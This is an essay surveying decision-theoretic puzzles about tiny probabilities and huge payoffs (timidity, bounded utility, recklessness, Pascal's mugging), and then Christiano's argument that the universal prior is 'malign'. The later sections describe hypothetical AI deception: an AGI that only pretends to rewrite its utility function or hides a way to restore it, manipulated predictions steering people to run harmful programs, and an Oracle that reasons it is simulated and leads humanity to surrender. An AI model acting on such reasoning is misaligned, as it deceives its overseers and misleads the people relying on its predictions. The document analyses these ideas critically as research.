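| Option A | $n$ | 0 | 0 |
| Option B | $n$ | $n$ | 0 |
| Option C | $n + N$ | 0 | 0 |

For some such numbers, a timid agent does not prefer C to B, because C is slightly less likely to produce anything. Suppose the $n$ lives in the first column are in another galaxy and will exist whatever she does. She is then choosing only between creating $n$ lives with probability $q$ and creating $N$ lives with probability $p$. She doesn't prefer the second option, even if it offers a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability.

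Timidity is also hard to defend when a gamble is improved in small steps. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer can modify it so that, in the cases where it would have saved 1,000, it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 the rest of the time. This is clearly an improvement. The next modification raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998, and later ones continue the pattern. After a thousand modifications, the machine saves $10^{1{,}003}$ people with a probability of 9.9% and otherwise saves nobody. A timid agent may have to say that this is no better than the original machine, but it is hard to say which modification she should have refused.

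With bounded utility, these odd choices turn up at ordinary probabilities too. Suppose a coin toss will give you $10^{10}$ happy years on heads. If that many years already bring you close enough to the bound, you should refuse to increase them to $10^{80}$ in exchange for one extra second of misery on tails. Bad outcomes need a bound as well, because a mugger can also make threats, and that bound is even harder to accept. In an example of Kosonen's, heads creates a large number of unhappy lives and tails gives one person a lollipop. Near the lower bound, it could be worth creating vastly more unhappy lives on heads to give a second person a lollipop on tails.

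Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that a bound on utility can make an agent behave even more strangely than a reckless one. Suppose an agent with bounded utility is almost certain that the world contains $10^{10}$ people, but there is a $10^{-18}$ chance that she is alone. One option adds $10^{60}$ happy lives if those people exist, and the other adds a single happy life if she is alone. If the value of $10^{10}$ lives is close enough to the bound, she should choose the second option, even though it offers only a tiny chance of a tiny gain.

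Whether she is close enough to the bound to make the absurd choice depends on how quickly her utility flattens out. If her distance from the bound halves with every million lives, it is below $10^{-3{,}000}$ by the time there are $10^{10}$ people, and she makes the absurd choice. With the formula used for the devil's tickets, applied to lives instead of years, she is still one ten-thousandth short of the bound at that population and chooses the $10^{60}$ lives. She would make the absurd choice only if the big world already contained more than about $10^{30}$ people. A defender of bounded utility can therefore choose a function that flattens slowly, so that the absurd choice arises only at much larger populations, but a higher or more distant bound also makes her more vulnerable to the mugger.

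### Better for no one

Kosonen also proves that agents who judge outcomes by total well-being but maximise expected bounded utility sometimes prefer a gamble that is better for nobody and worse for some people. This violates Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it is better for some people and at least as good for everyone else.

A constructed case shows why. A million people each value every extra happy year as much as the last. A planner can give each of them 10 years for certain, or toss one coin for all of them and give everyone 22 years on heads and nothing on tails. Each person expects 11 years from the coin, so each prefers it. But if the planner values a total of $T$ years at $T/(T + 10^7)$, the certain option is worth 0.5 and the coin only half of 0.6875, or about 0.34. The planner therefore chooses the certain option, although everyone prefers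 the coin. A higher bound would not prevent this, because with enough people the value of the certain option comes arbitrarily close to the bound, while the coin is never worth more than half of it.

Some people will side with the planner because they think one coin flip that could leave everyone with nothing is worse than a million separate flips. But utilitarians often rely on Ex Ante Pareto when they argue against egalitarians, so they can't easily give it up. Kosonen adds that discounting small probabilities also leads to violations of the principle, so this result is no reason to prefer discounting to bounding utility.

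### What recklessness leads to

A reckless agent avoids all of this, but values some gambles more than any prize they could yield. Beckstead and Thomas derive this from recklessness alone, although the St Petersburg game had made it seem peculiar to expected utility. Given any payoff $x_0$, a reckless agent prefers a 1/2 chance of some payoff $x_1$ to a certain $x_0$, a 1/4 chance of some $x_2$ to a certain $x_1$, and so on. Suppose a single gamble offers a 1/2 chance of $x_1$, a 1/4 chance of $x_2$, a 1/8 chance of $x_3$ and so on. It is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of $x_2$ and nothing otherwise, so it is better than a certain $x_1$. By the same reasoning, it is better than $x_2$, $x_3$ and every other prize in the gamble.

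She can lose money because of this. In Kosonen's version, she holds a game that pays one unit more than St Petersburg on every result. Her result is bound to be finite, so she knows that once she sees it, she will pay 100 dollars to exchange it for a fresh St Petersburg game. The game she has now is better than a fresh one, so she pays 50 dollars to stop anyone from making her that offer, even though she could have kept her game for free. The 100 dollars could be any finite sum, which makes this money pump more expensive than the ones used against people who discount small probabilities.

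Recklessness about finite payoffs also leads to an obsession with infinite ones. If a reckless agent prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some enormous finite lifespan to 100 years for certain, she must also prefer the same chance of living forever to those 100 years, since living forever is better still. The same reasoning applies at any probability, so she prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good.

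This may change her behaviour less than one would expect. Civilisations that survive and flourish are probably in the best position to find infinite value if it exists, so she might pursue much the same goals as everybody else. But her reasons would be peculiar. Her main reason not to smoke would be that she might otherwise die before someone discovers how to give her infinite value, and the pain of lung cancer would hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas also imagine descendants of ours who are almost sure, correctly, that infinite value is impossible. They could build a utopia, but if they were reckless they would probably spend nearly everything on research into infinite payoffs until they were completely certain that it would fail.

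It may not be enough to reject recklessness, either, because one could be wrong to reject it. Suppose you treat uncertainty about value like any other uncertainty, and rank one option above another whenever every theory you take seriously says it is at least as good and some theory says it is better. If each theory maximises expected utility and so do you, a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies that your utility function is a weighted sum of theirs:

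$$u = \alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2 + \dots + \alpha_n u_n$$

All the weights are positive, so if any one of the functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum. A small credence in one reckless theory therefore makes you reckless. You can avoid this by acting only on the theory you find most credible, but it is at least as plausible that the result shows a flaw in using a weighted sum to handle uncertainty about value.

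### The case for recklessness

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that the alternatives to recklessness are worse. One of his arguments relies on stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Almost everyone accepts that one should prefer the dominant gamble.

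To keep the table small, Barrett illustrates the idea with a long shot that has a 1-in-5 chance of paying off. The agent can save one life for certain or take the long shot. The background row shows the number of happy lives elsewhere, which the agent can't affect.

| Probability | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure thing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
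| Background | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Long shot + background | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sure thing + background | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With the background included, the long shot leads to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1,000 lives, each equally likely, and the sure thing leads to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, also equally likely, so the long shot dominates. If lives elsewhere make no difference to which option is better, the long shot must also be better without them. The same construction works for a one-in-a-million chance, with a background that ranges evenly from 0 to 999,999.

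Wilkinson assumes that a fixed quantity of value that exists whatever an agent does shouldn't affect her choice. This is weaker than assuming that the background never matters. As Kosonen sets out his argument, the agent prefers the long shot while she is uncertain about a suitable background. It would be odd to prefer it now if she would refuse it whatever she learned the background to be, so she must prefer it given at least one exact background. But that background is a fixed quantity, so by Wilkinson's assumption she should prefer the long shot whatever the quantity is.

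Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the principles behind such arguments are inconsistent with recklessness or with each other. One of them is separability, the principle that adding the same background to two options never changes which is better. Consider a St Petersburg game $W$, which pays 2 lives, 4 lives, 8 lives and so on, and two slightly worse games, $X$ and $Y$, which pay 1, 3, 7 and so on with the same probabilities. $W$ dominates both. By separability, two copies of $W$ are then better than $X$ and $Y$ together. But Russell uses an extra coin to arrange the payoffs like this:

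| Extra coin, number of flips | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2 | Heads, 3 | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2 | Tails, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W$ | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| $X$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| $Y$ | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X + Y$ | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

$X$ and $Y$ each still have a 1/2 chance of yielding 1, a 1/4 chance of yielding 3 and so on, but together they always yield exactly twice what $W$ does. Two copies of $W$ can't be better than a combination that always gives the same result, so anyone who values every life equally has to give up either separability or stochastic dominance.

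The step about finding out the background fails for a similar reason. A game that pays one unit more than St Petersburg is better than St Petersburg, but every result it could have is worse than a fresh St Petersburg game. A reckless agent therefore already prefers a game that she would want to exchange whatever its result, so she can't defend recklessness with a principle that rules out such preferences.

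If we restrict separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes, the argument for recklessness works. But Russell asks why anyone would accept only the restricted version. The reason for accepting separability was that distant events we can't affect are irrelevant, and this applies equally to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Barrett adds that the restricted principle would hardly ever apply, since nobody can be certain that no ancient Egyptian tossed a St Petersburg coin. Russell doesn't claim to know whether recklessness is correct, and concludes that "all of the consistent views that emerge are very strange."

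His reply removes much of the support for recklessness but doesn't make timidity more attractive. The table with the long shot still shows that an agent who turns down the long shot must either let lives elsewhere affect her choice or sometimes choose a dominated option.

### Letting background uncertainty decide

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, treats stochastic dominance as the only requirement on rational choice. An agent must reject an option if another one dominates it, and otherwise she may choose freely. This seems far too permissive, because it lets her refuse even a very favourable bet. For example, a coin toss that wins 2 units or loses 1 doesn't dominate doing nothing, since the toss is more likely to leave her with a loss.

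Tarsney answers that everyone already faces uncertainty from other sources. An investor who cares about her wealth at retirement is unsure what her other assets will be worth, and someone who cares about the total value in the world is very unsure how much it already contains. With enough background uncertainty of this kind, the coin toss dominates.

To see how this works, suppose her uncertainty about the background follows a curve with a peak in the middle, and that the chance of a very low total shrinks by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, for every $b$ units further down. Losing 1 unit then multiplies the chance of ending below any very low level by $e^{1/b}$, and winning 2 multiplies it by $e^{-2/b}$. For the coin toss to dominate, it must not make such results more likely, so it has to satisfy

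$$\frac{1}{2}e^{1/b} + \frac{1}{2}e^{-2/b} \le 1$$

When $b$ is 1, the left side is about 1.43 and she may refuse. When $b$ is 10, it is about 0.96. The toss then makes bad totals less likely and good ones more likely, so she has to accept it.

Now let a mugger ask for 1 unit in return for a chance $p$ of an enormous prize. She loses 1 unit with probability $1 - p$, and even an infinitely large prize can do no more than rule out a bad total in the cases where she wins. Paying can therefore dominate only if

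$$(1 - p)\,e^{1/b} \le 1$$

which means that $p$ must be at least about $1/b$. If $b$ is a million, she must accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of a large enough prize, but may refuse any chance below about one in a million, however much the mugger promises. The same rule makes ordinary gambles mandatory and leaves extreme long shots optional, and nobody has to choose a cut-off.

The protection depends on how uncertain she is. Bostrom's Pascal could keep his wallet as long as $b$ was below about $10^{16}$. But someone who cares about all the value in the universe may be far more uncertain than that, and would then have to pay if the promise was large enough. Kosonen points out more generally that stochastic dominance can require reckless choices given a suitable background, and Wilkinson's argument relies on such backgrounds. Tarsney's rule also makes an agent's duties depend on what she believes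 about remote galaxies, which was one of the main complaints about timidity. Tarsney accepts that this dependence seems implausible at first, but defends it.

In a later paper, *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) also argues against requiring agents to be timid. He observes that in real decisions the large outcome usually already has a substantial probability, and one's action shifts that probability only slightly. A voter's candidate may have about a 50% chance of winning with or without her vote. People who dislike long shots should presumably also dislike giving up a sure benefit for such a small shift, but bounded utility doesn't reliably rule out that trade.

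The arctangent, a function that always increases but levels off at about 1.57 in one direction and −1.57 in the other, shows how this happens. *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining*, a discussion on LessWrong, mentions it as a possible measure of utility. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth a million units or minus a million. In either case, one more unit adds only about $10^{-12}$ to the arctangent. Shifting one billionth of the probability from the bad future to the good one adds about $3 \times 10^{-9}$, which is 3,000 times as much. An agent with this utility function is therefore more fanatical than someone who simply adds up value, because the agent would give up a certain unit for the shift, while the other person would keep the unit because she values the shift at only 0.002 units.

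Tarsney proves that anyone who refuses all such trades must have circular preferences, violate a very weak dominance principle or deny that every outcome could be better or worse. He recommends a middle position in which agents may have no preference either way about extreme long shots, so Pascal would be allowed to refuse but also to pay.

### Moderation with a vague boundary

Barrett thinks recklessness is so implausible that only very strong arguments could justify it, and that the existing ones fall short. He compares the devil's trades to the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. Similarly, lowering a probability by 0.1% never seems to make it negligible, although 1 in $10^{21}$ clearly is. If the boundary is vague, we should expect each trade to look good and the whole series to look terrible,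 but a reckless agent can explain only why each trade looks good.

This explains well why the trilemma is so puzzling, but it doesn't settle when the dying person should stop. She has to accept or refuse each ticket, and wherever she stops, she refuses a trade that seems as good as the previous one.

Barrett prefers the version of discounting that looks only at the changes an option makes to what would have happened anyway, which stops remote galaxies from affecting the choice. But an agent who uses it sometimes picks a dominated option, and she can also accept a series of trades that loses her money. Suppose she ignores probabilities of 5% or less and has a certain million dollars. A trader offers her 50 dollars in return for a 5% risk of losing the million. She ignores the risk and pays a small fee to make the trade. She then accepts the same deal again for another fee, which leaves her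 with 100 dollars and a 10% risk. Finally, he offers her the certain million back in return for the 100 dollars. This would raise her current chance of having the million by 10 percentage points, which she can't ignore, so she pays a third fee and ends up where she started, minus the three fees.

Barrett replies that reckless agents are open to worse exploitation, and that either kind of agent can avoid being exploited by making a plan and sticking to it. He is right that money pumps don't favour recklessness. But an adversary needs a St Petersburg game to exploit the reckless agent in this way, and nobody has one to offer, whereas three ordinary trades are enough to exploit an agent who measures everything from her current position.

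### Setting the theory aside

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel would add a fourth option to the trilemma. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), he argues that decision theory is a model of rational choice, and that a model can fail outside the range it was built for. Physicists use both quantum mechanics and general relativity although they haven't reconciled them, and don't insist on applying both to every problem. Schwitzgebel suggests that we may disregard decision theory's recommendations below some vague level of probability, and that we shouldn't expect a precise account of where that level lies.

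In the comments on Schwitzgebel's post, Richard Chappell objects that this doesn't avoid the trilemma, because anyone whose dispositions cover all of the devil's offers is reckless, timid or non-transitive, with or without a formal theory. Schwitzgebel answers that it is reasonable not to commit in advance. If he met the devil, he would have to rethink so much about the world that he can't say now what it would be reasonable to do. He isn't even sure that someone who lived for $10^{500}$ years would still be him.

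The answer works for a person who will almost certainly never meet the devil. It helps less if someone has to write a rule for others to follow, because the rule must either give a result for every offer or leave the decision to whoever applies it. Refusing to commit also doesn't protect against a mugger, who only needs to find out what his victim does when the time comes.

### Changing one's own values

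An agent who could rewrite her own values might remove the weakness altogether. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss this for an artificial general intelligence, a machine that can reason about any subject as well as people can. Their example is a machine that cares only about the number of paperclips. A stranger claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the machine hands over a few resources. Even a $10^{-12}$ probability that the threat is real could be enough to make the machine comply. Miller et al. suggest the machine might therefore change its utility function so that giving in to such threats no longer maximises its utility.

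They expect a machine to make such a change only if it expects to do better by its *old* utility function, it cares how others will treat it, and others can see at least part of its new values. All three conditions make sense for ordinary blackmail, where a visible refusal to pay deters threats and the machine ends up with more paperclips.

The condition about the old utility function is much harder to meet when the stakes are astronomical. Before the change, a machine with unbounded utility faces the same calculation as an agent who considers committing herself never to pay. Rewriting its values changes only how firmly it would keep the commitment. Adopting a bounded utility function would look even worse by its old values, because it would be giving up its chance of the largest gains.

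The machine would also need a rule for which demands to resist. Miller and colleagues note that blackmail is hard to define, since a barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays is also making a demand. A definition broad enough to cover every mugger might rule out useful bargains, while one limited to threats would leave out Bostrom's mugger, who threatens nobody.

Other agents may also doubt that the change is real. A machine does best by its old values if it only pretends to change, or hides a mechanism that will later restore them. A mugger who suspects this has a reason to make the threat anyway and see whether the machine pays.

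## Can other agents manipulate a prior from a distance?

An agent who bounds her utility, or commits to never paying a mugger, still needs a source of probabilities. In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may be a dangerous source, because the inhabitants of the worlds it gives weight to might control its predictions. He therefore suspects that the prior is "malign". A hypothesis whose predictions such inhabitants have chosen is called a malign hypothesis.

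### How a short program could mislead

Christiano imagines that we build a camera, record the bits it produces, and use the universal prior to predict the next bits before making an economically important decision. The prediction depends on the weights of the programs whose output has matched the camera's so far. If the programs that continue with a 1 have three times the total weight of those that continue with a 0, the predicted probability of a 1 is 75%.

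His argument then goes as follows:

1. Some very short programs compute whole worlds. If such a world runs for long enough, intelligent life may evolve in it and spread.
2. The inhabitants study their physics and find that a short program could generate their world. They realise that this program has a noticeable weight in the universal prior, and that people elsewhere may be using that prior.
3. A program also needs a rule for reading bits out of the world it computes, such as recording one particular spot at regular intervals. The inhabitants work out which rules are simplest and take control of the spots that these rules would record.
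4. They simulate other civilisations, look for people who make important decisions with the universal prior, and copy those people's data onto the spots they control.
5. Their program now fits the data as well as the true explanation does. When an important decision comes up, the inhabitants write whatever will lead the predictor to act as they want.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) uses an analogy to explain why the shortest program might take such a detour. In a modified version of the programming language Python, you have to type every letter of a command ten times. The command "exec" still runs any ordinary Python code you give it as text, so the shortest way to write almost any long program is to type "exec" with each letter repeated ten times and then write the rest normally. Similarly, the shortest description of what a person will type next might be a program that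 computes a simpler universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

Xu's example of a simple universe is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule determines whether each cell is on, based on how many of its neighbours were on. Xu allows about 4 bytes for the rule, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for a way of reading out bits, and rounds the total up to 16. The starting pattern is the most speculative part. Eight bytes are enough to describe any pattern in an 8-by-8 square, and Xu guesses that one of these patterns eventually produces intelligent life. To allow for errors, Xu suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits.

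A program that predicts correctly at first and later makes false predictions need not be longer than one that always predicts correctly, because it doesn't have to specify when the false predictions start. It contains only the rules of a world, whose inhabitants decide for themselves to predict well until lying benefits them.

### Counting the bits

The inhabitants succeed only if their program has more weight than the honest hypothesis, which computes our universe and reads the data from the camera. The honest program is also fairly long, because it has to single out one device on one planet at one time and specify how to turn the magnetised spots on its hard drive into bits.

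The numbers in this constructed example show what has to be compared:

| What has to be specified | Honest hypothesis | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The physics of our universe | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Which data in our universe to predict | 300 bits | 90 bits |
| The inhabitants' own world | – | 150 bits |
| The rule for reading bits out of it | – | 40 bits |
| The inhabitants' decision to try | – | 10 bits |
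| Total | 700 bits | 690 bits |

The honest program has to specify one of $2^{300}$ combinations of place, time and way of reading a string of bits. Most of these are useless, such as those that read from empty space or the inside of a star. The inhabitants care only about data that someone is using for an important decision, and there are $2^{90}$ such cases in the example.

Only some of the malign hypothesis's 690 bits come from the length of its program. The inhabitants have many universes and many predictors to choose from, and if they spend only a small share of their effort imitating this agent's data, the hypothesis loses weight in proportion. A share of 1 in $2^{490}$ is equivalent to 490 extra bits. If only one such civilisation in 1,024 tries at all, that is equivalent to another 10 bits.

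The malign hypothesis is 10 bits shorter, which gives it odds of $2^{10}$ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. Our physics takes the same number of bits in both columns. The malign hypothesis is shorter because the inhabitants locate the data with 210 fewer bits, and everything else it adds takes only 200. If their world took 20 more bits to describe, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 in favour of the honest hypothesis.

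Nobody knows the numbers well enough to tell which side wins, and Xu's estimates don't clearly favour the inhabitants. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the inhabitants can concentrate on predictors whose language makes their world easy to describe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a language, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Ignoring the other universes and decisions saves the inhabitants 30 to 40 bits, but the lowest estimate for the length of their world's description is 80 bits.

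Xu also argues that the saving could be far greater, because it takes at least a megabyte of information to pick out an important decision that someone makes with a particular version of the universal prior. The few hundred bytes needed to specify another world are trivial in comparison. However, a much shorter program may explain a megabyte of observations. If the honest program can generate all of them from 700 bits of physics and location, the malign hypothesis must use fewer than 700 bits to outweigh it.

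### How this differs from a spoken threat

In the example, the malign hypothesis has a probability of 1,024 in 1,025, or about 99.9%, if no other hypothesis fits the data. Discounting small probabilities doesn't remove it, because it is the most probable hypothesis. An agent who ignored all probabilities below 1 in 1,000 would discard the honest hypothesis, which has a probability of 1 in 1,025.

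The mugger's story was almost certainly false, so he had to promise an enormous reward to make it worth acting on. The inhabitants of a simulated world don't need to promise one. Xu suggests that they might want to influence which program people write and run next, perhaps so that people unwittingly recreate them in our universe. Suppose the agent asks whether a new program will run her city's power grid safely, and the malign hypothesis predicts that it will. She then runs it because she is 99.9% sure that it will do an ordinary job well. Bounding her utility doesn't change this decision, and neither does a leverage penalty, since the prediction doesn't give her power over vast numbers of people.

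The inhabitants can also make threats by having their program predict that a catastrophe will happen unless she takes a particular series of actions. Pascal could dismiss such a warning as a stranger's lie, but this one comes from her own best-supported account of the world.

A commenter on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) suggests that a better decision theory could solve the problem by having the agent refuse to act on manipulated predictions, so that nobody would have a reason to manipulate them. This resembles a commitment never to pay muggers, but it is harder to carry out because manipulated predictions are harder to recognise than muggings. Another commenter replies that, to the agent, malign hypotheses are just beliefs about what the world is like. The agent needs beliefs to decide anything, including whether someone has tampered with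 its beliefs.

### What the mathematics guarantees

If a computable process generates the data, predictions made with the universal prior are mathematically guaranteed to become accurate once there are enough observations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a formal study of learning among several agents, derives this guarantee from a more general theorem.

To see how the guarantee works in the example, suppose the honest hypothesis is true and predicts every bit with certainty. The predictor's surprise at each bit is $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the bit that came next. The product of these probabilities is the probability that the prior gave to the whole string, which is at least $2^{-700}$ because the honest program alone contributes that much. So the total surprise never exceeds 700 bits, however long the predictor runs.

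Each time the predictor gives a probability of only 1 in 1,025 to what actually happens, it uses up about 10 bits of surprise, so it can make a mistake this large only about 70 times. A false prediction also eliminates the malign hypothesis that made it, so another mistake requires another malign hypothesis.

But the guarantee doesn't cover when the mistakes happen. While both hypotheses predict the same bits, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 even after a billion correct predictions. The inhabitants may need only one mistake if they wait for a decision that nobody can reverse.

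Commenters on Xu's post disagree about how reassuring this is. One points out that agents inside the hypotheses can't take over as long as the predictor can learn from enough data. This commenter thinks they are dangerous only where the universal prior already works badly for other reasons, such as the predictor being part of the world it is predicting. Another agrees that the problem would be unimportant if the predictor got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from its mistakes, but objects that the agents could misbehave only when there is no feedback.

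The rest of Christiano's argument is conjecture. No theorem shows that very simple worlds produce beings who want to influence other universes, that such beings could find the right spots to write on, or that their programs together outweigh the honest one. The guarantee in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* holds whether or not the competing programs contain any beings, so it can't settle these questions. People have mostly argued about them in online posts. Abram Demski's index *Malign Prior Arguments* (2026) lists ten such posts, including sceptical ones by Charlie Steiner and the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist.

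### Could the inhabitants control their output?

One objection starts from the kind of Turing machine often used to define the universal prior. It calculates on one set of tapes and writes its output on another, which it never reads. The inhabitants live in the calculations, so nothing they observe depends on the output. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, there is an equally simple one that writes a 0. A small machine with ten internal states might have 80 output rules, each of which can write a 0, a 1 or nothing. That makes $3^{80}$ combinations, and the inhabitants have no evidence about which one their machine uses.

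Christiano replies that the agents can try many channels at once. They could write the data in the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter, build a quadrillion cameras, or encode the bits as two frequencies of high-energy light. If a machine reads the two frequencies the wrong way round, it swaps 0s and 1s from the beginning. Its output then doesn't match the predictor's data, so it is ruled out and does no harm. A machine that reads them correctly prints the whole message, including the false bit at the end.

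This answers the worry about symmetry well, but it doesn't show that channels take few bits to specify. Picking out one of $3^{80}$ combinations takes about 127 bits. If the inhabitants had to guess every rule correctly, the reading rule in the table would take 127 bits instead of 40, and the honest hypothesis would have a 77-bit advantage. Christiano thinks that far fewer of the rules matter. He also points out that the honest program needs equally special rules to read a particular hard drive, which nobody designed to be easy to read. The inhabitants can at least choose an easily described spot, format and starting time.

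The same critic proposes a rival program that would have the inhabitants' advantage without their motives. It would look directly for data that matters to someone using the universal prior, and then predict that data honestly. Christiano doubts that such a program would be short enough, because it would have to describe the prior explicitly, whereas intelligent life can evolve from a few simple rules and work out the prior for itself. The critic answers that evolving life from simple rules is wasteful too. The two ended up with different intuitions about which approach is shorter.

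Agents in different worlds might also want different things, so that their influence cancels out. Xu thinks the simplest world could still dominate any particular decision, because a program 10 bits shorter than its rivals has 1,024 times the weight of each. If a hundred worlds were equally simple, the agents in each could try to influence the decision with a probability of 1%, and the winners might gain enough to make this worthwhile for all of them.

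### Could they know what to write?

Nostalgebraist objects that the inhabitants cannot know enough about the predictor. No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so nobody in a computable world can use it. The inhabitants can therefore simulate only people who use some computable substitute, which causes two problems.

The first problem is speed. The substitute matters to the inhabitants only if it considers their program. They therefore have to simulate a world containing a predictor that simulates *their* world, which contains another simulation, and so on. Every level includes galaxies that have nothing to do with the prediction, so each simulated copy runs much more slowly than the one above it. By the time the inhabitants find out which of their actions the predictor reads, it may be far too late to take them.

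Nobody can use the universal prior, and a sensible substitute would favour fast programs as well as short ones, because computing an entire universe takes too long. The malign hypothesis is a short program that takes extremely long to run, so the inhabitants of the universe it computes could influence the universal prior but would have little influence on the faster methods people might use instead.

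In response, one commenter compares the inhabitants to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess which experts the officials will trust, and exploit this, without building a copy of the government. Similarly, the inhabitants might rely on general reasoning about predictors instead of simulating them in full. Nostalgebraist accepts that such approximations may be possible, but does not think we can assume that they make no difference. For example, an engineer who ignores the very thin layer of air that clings to an aircraft's wing gets the forces on the whole wing wrong.

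Self-reference poses another puzzle, because inhabitants who could see what a predictor expects them to do could do the opposite. Christiano has worked on mathematical models that avoid such contradictions by making some answers random. One commenter fears that any message sent under these conditions would become noise. Another replies that if only two out of $2^{100}$ possible messages were consistent, the message would still convey 99 bits. Nobody in the discussion had a model that could show who was right.

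Limiting running time may not remove the danger either. A commenter on Wyeth's post prefers a predictor that considers only programs below a certain length and running time, and notes that its total error has a similar bound. But such a limit would probably also exclude the program that simply simulates our universe, because it would take far too long to run. The remaining programs would have to use shortcuts, and another commenter worries that the best of them might be an efficient reasoner with goals of its own.

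Steiner estimated the lengths of the two kinds of program, at first expecting the malign ones to be longer because there are many complicated worlds to manipulate and only a few simple worlds whose inhabitants could manipulate them. In the table above, this is the extra length needed to pick out one agent's data from everything the inhabitants might imitate. The estimates changed Steiner's mind. In the resulting post, Steiner is about 85% confident that the prior is malign but considers this no big deal. The main doubt was whether someone might find a clever way to describe physics from an observer's point of view, which would make the honest hypothesis shorter.

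Xu also concedes that the universal prior's malignity probably doesn't matter in practice, because the prior is so hard to approximate, but thinks similar arguments apply to cases that do matter.

### A predictor that leaves itself out of the world

Wyeth used to think there was nothing to fix, because if the universal prior gives a high probability to living in a manipulated simulation, perhaps we should too. Conversations at a conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat, changed Wyeth's mind by showing that the prior leaves something out.

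A predictor that uses the universal prior treats the world as a program that sends it bits. It doesn't represent itself as a physical object in that world, so it has no more reason to expect its data to come from a sensor attached to a computer than from a dust cloud. But anything that makes predictions about our universe must be running somewhere in it, and a predictor that took this into account could rule out almost every dust cloud in advance.

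Wyeth calls the predictor's universe Predictoria and the manipulators' universe Adversaria. Adversaria's inhabitants simulate only decision-makers, so the malign hypothesis can leave out most of the information about where the predictor is, which the honest hypothesis has to encode in full. Suppose that, in the constructed example, only $2^{100}$ of the $2^{300}$ possible sources of data belong to a predictor. If the agent took into account that she is a predictor, the honest hypothesis would need only 100 bits to locate the data, or 500 in total, making it 190 bits shorter than the malign one. The inhabitants' advantage in the table therefore comes almost entirely from the agent's ignorance about herself.

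Wei Dai, whose comment Wyeth quotes, describes a case in which Adversaria doesn't need simpler physics. Both universes have the same laws but different starting conditions, and Adversaria builds a trillion physical replicas of Predictoria, with hidden machines that can interfere at crucial moments. If each replica is about as easy to locate as the original, it gets about the same weight, so the replicas together outweigh the original by a trillion to one, or about 40 bits. Adversaria's inhabitants can also shut down a replica after interfering in it and start a new one from an untouched copy, so the predictor never sees enough normal days to rule the replicas out.

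Wyeth answers that the predictor should eventually learn that it isn't in a world of this kind. Crucial moments have short descriptions, and the number of short descriptions is limited, so these moments become rarer over time. But the predictor could take many years to learn this, and in the meantime fear of interference might still affect important decisions.

Several of Wyeth's doubts remain. Adversaria has to be simple and to develop intelligent life fairly quickly, since a very late moment in its history could take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants need vast computing power and must care a great deal about universes they will never see, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with other manipulators whom they can't easily predict. Even if all these conditions are met, Wyeth doesn't expect Adversaria to start with a huge advantage over the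 alternatives. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice, although the argument has no obvious logical flaw.

### Does the argument need the universal prior?

David Matolcsi thinks most of this discussion is a distraction. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) replaces the short programs with a story about an Oracle, an extremely intelligent machine that honestly predicts what people will observe. In the story, humanity is in a dispute with an alien civilisation and asks the Oracle whether, in ten years, the President will approve of the outcome if humanity goes to war, and whether the President will approve if it gives in to the aliens' demands.

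By any normal calculation, humanity would win the war and the President would be pleased. But the Oracle reasons that a decision this important is rare in the real world, while simulators could easily run it millions of times, so it concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It also estimates that most civilisations have values closer to the aliens' than to ours, so the simulators probably want Oracles to favour the aliens and would reward that answer by showing the Oracle a satisfied President. The Oracle therefore predicts that giving in will lead to approval, and in the real world humanity surrenders its territory.

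Matolcsi sees two mistakes here, one of which is overlooking that the Oracle and the humans can reasonably disagree about whether they are in a simulation. A simulation that uses little computation might contain only the Oracle and what it observes. A farmer on the border who is aware of his own life therefore has evidence against being in such a simulation, but the Oracle can't have that evidence.

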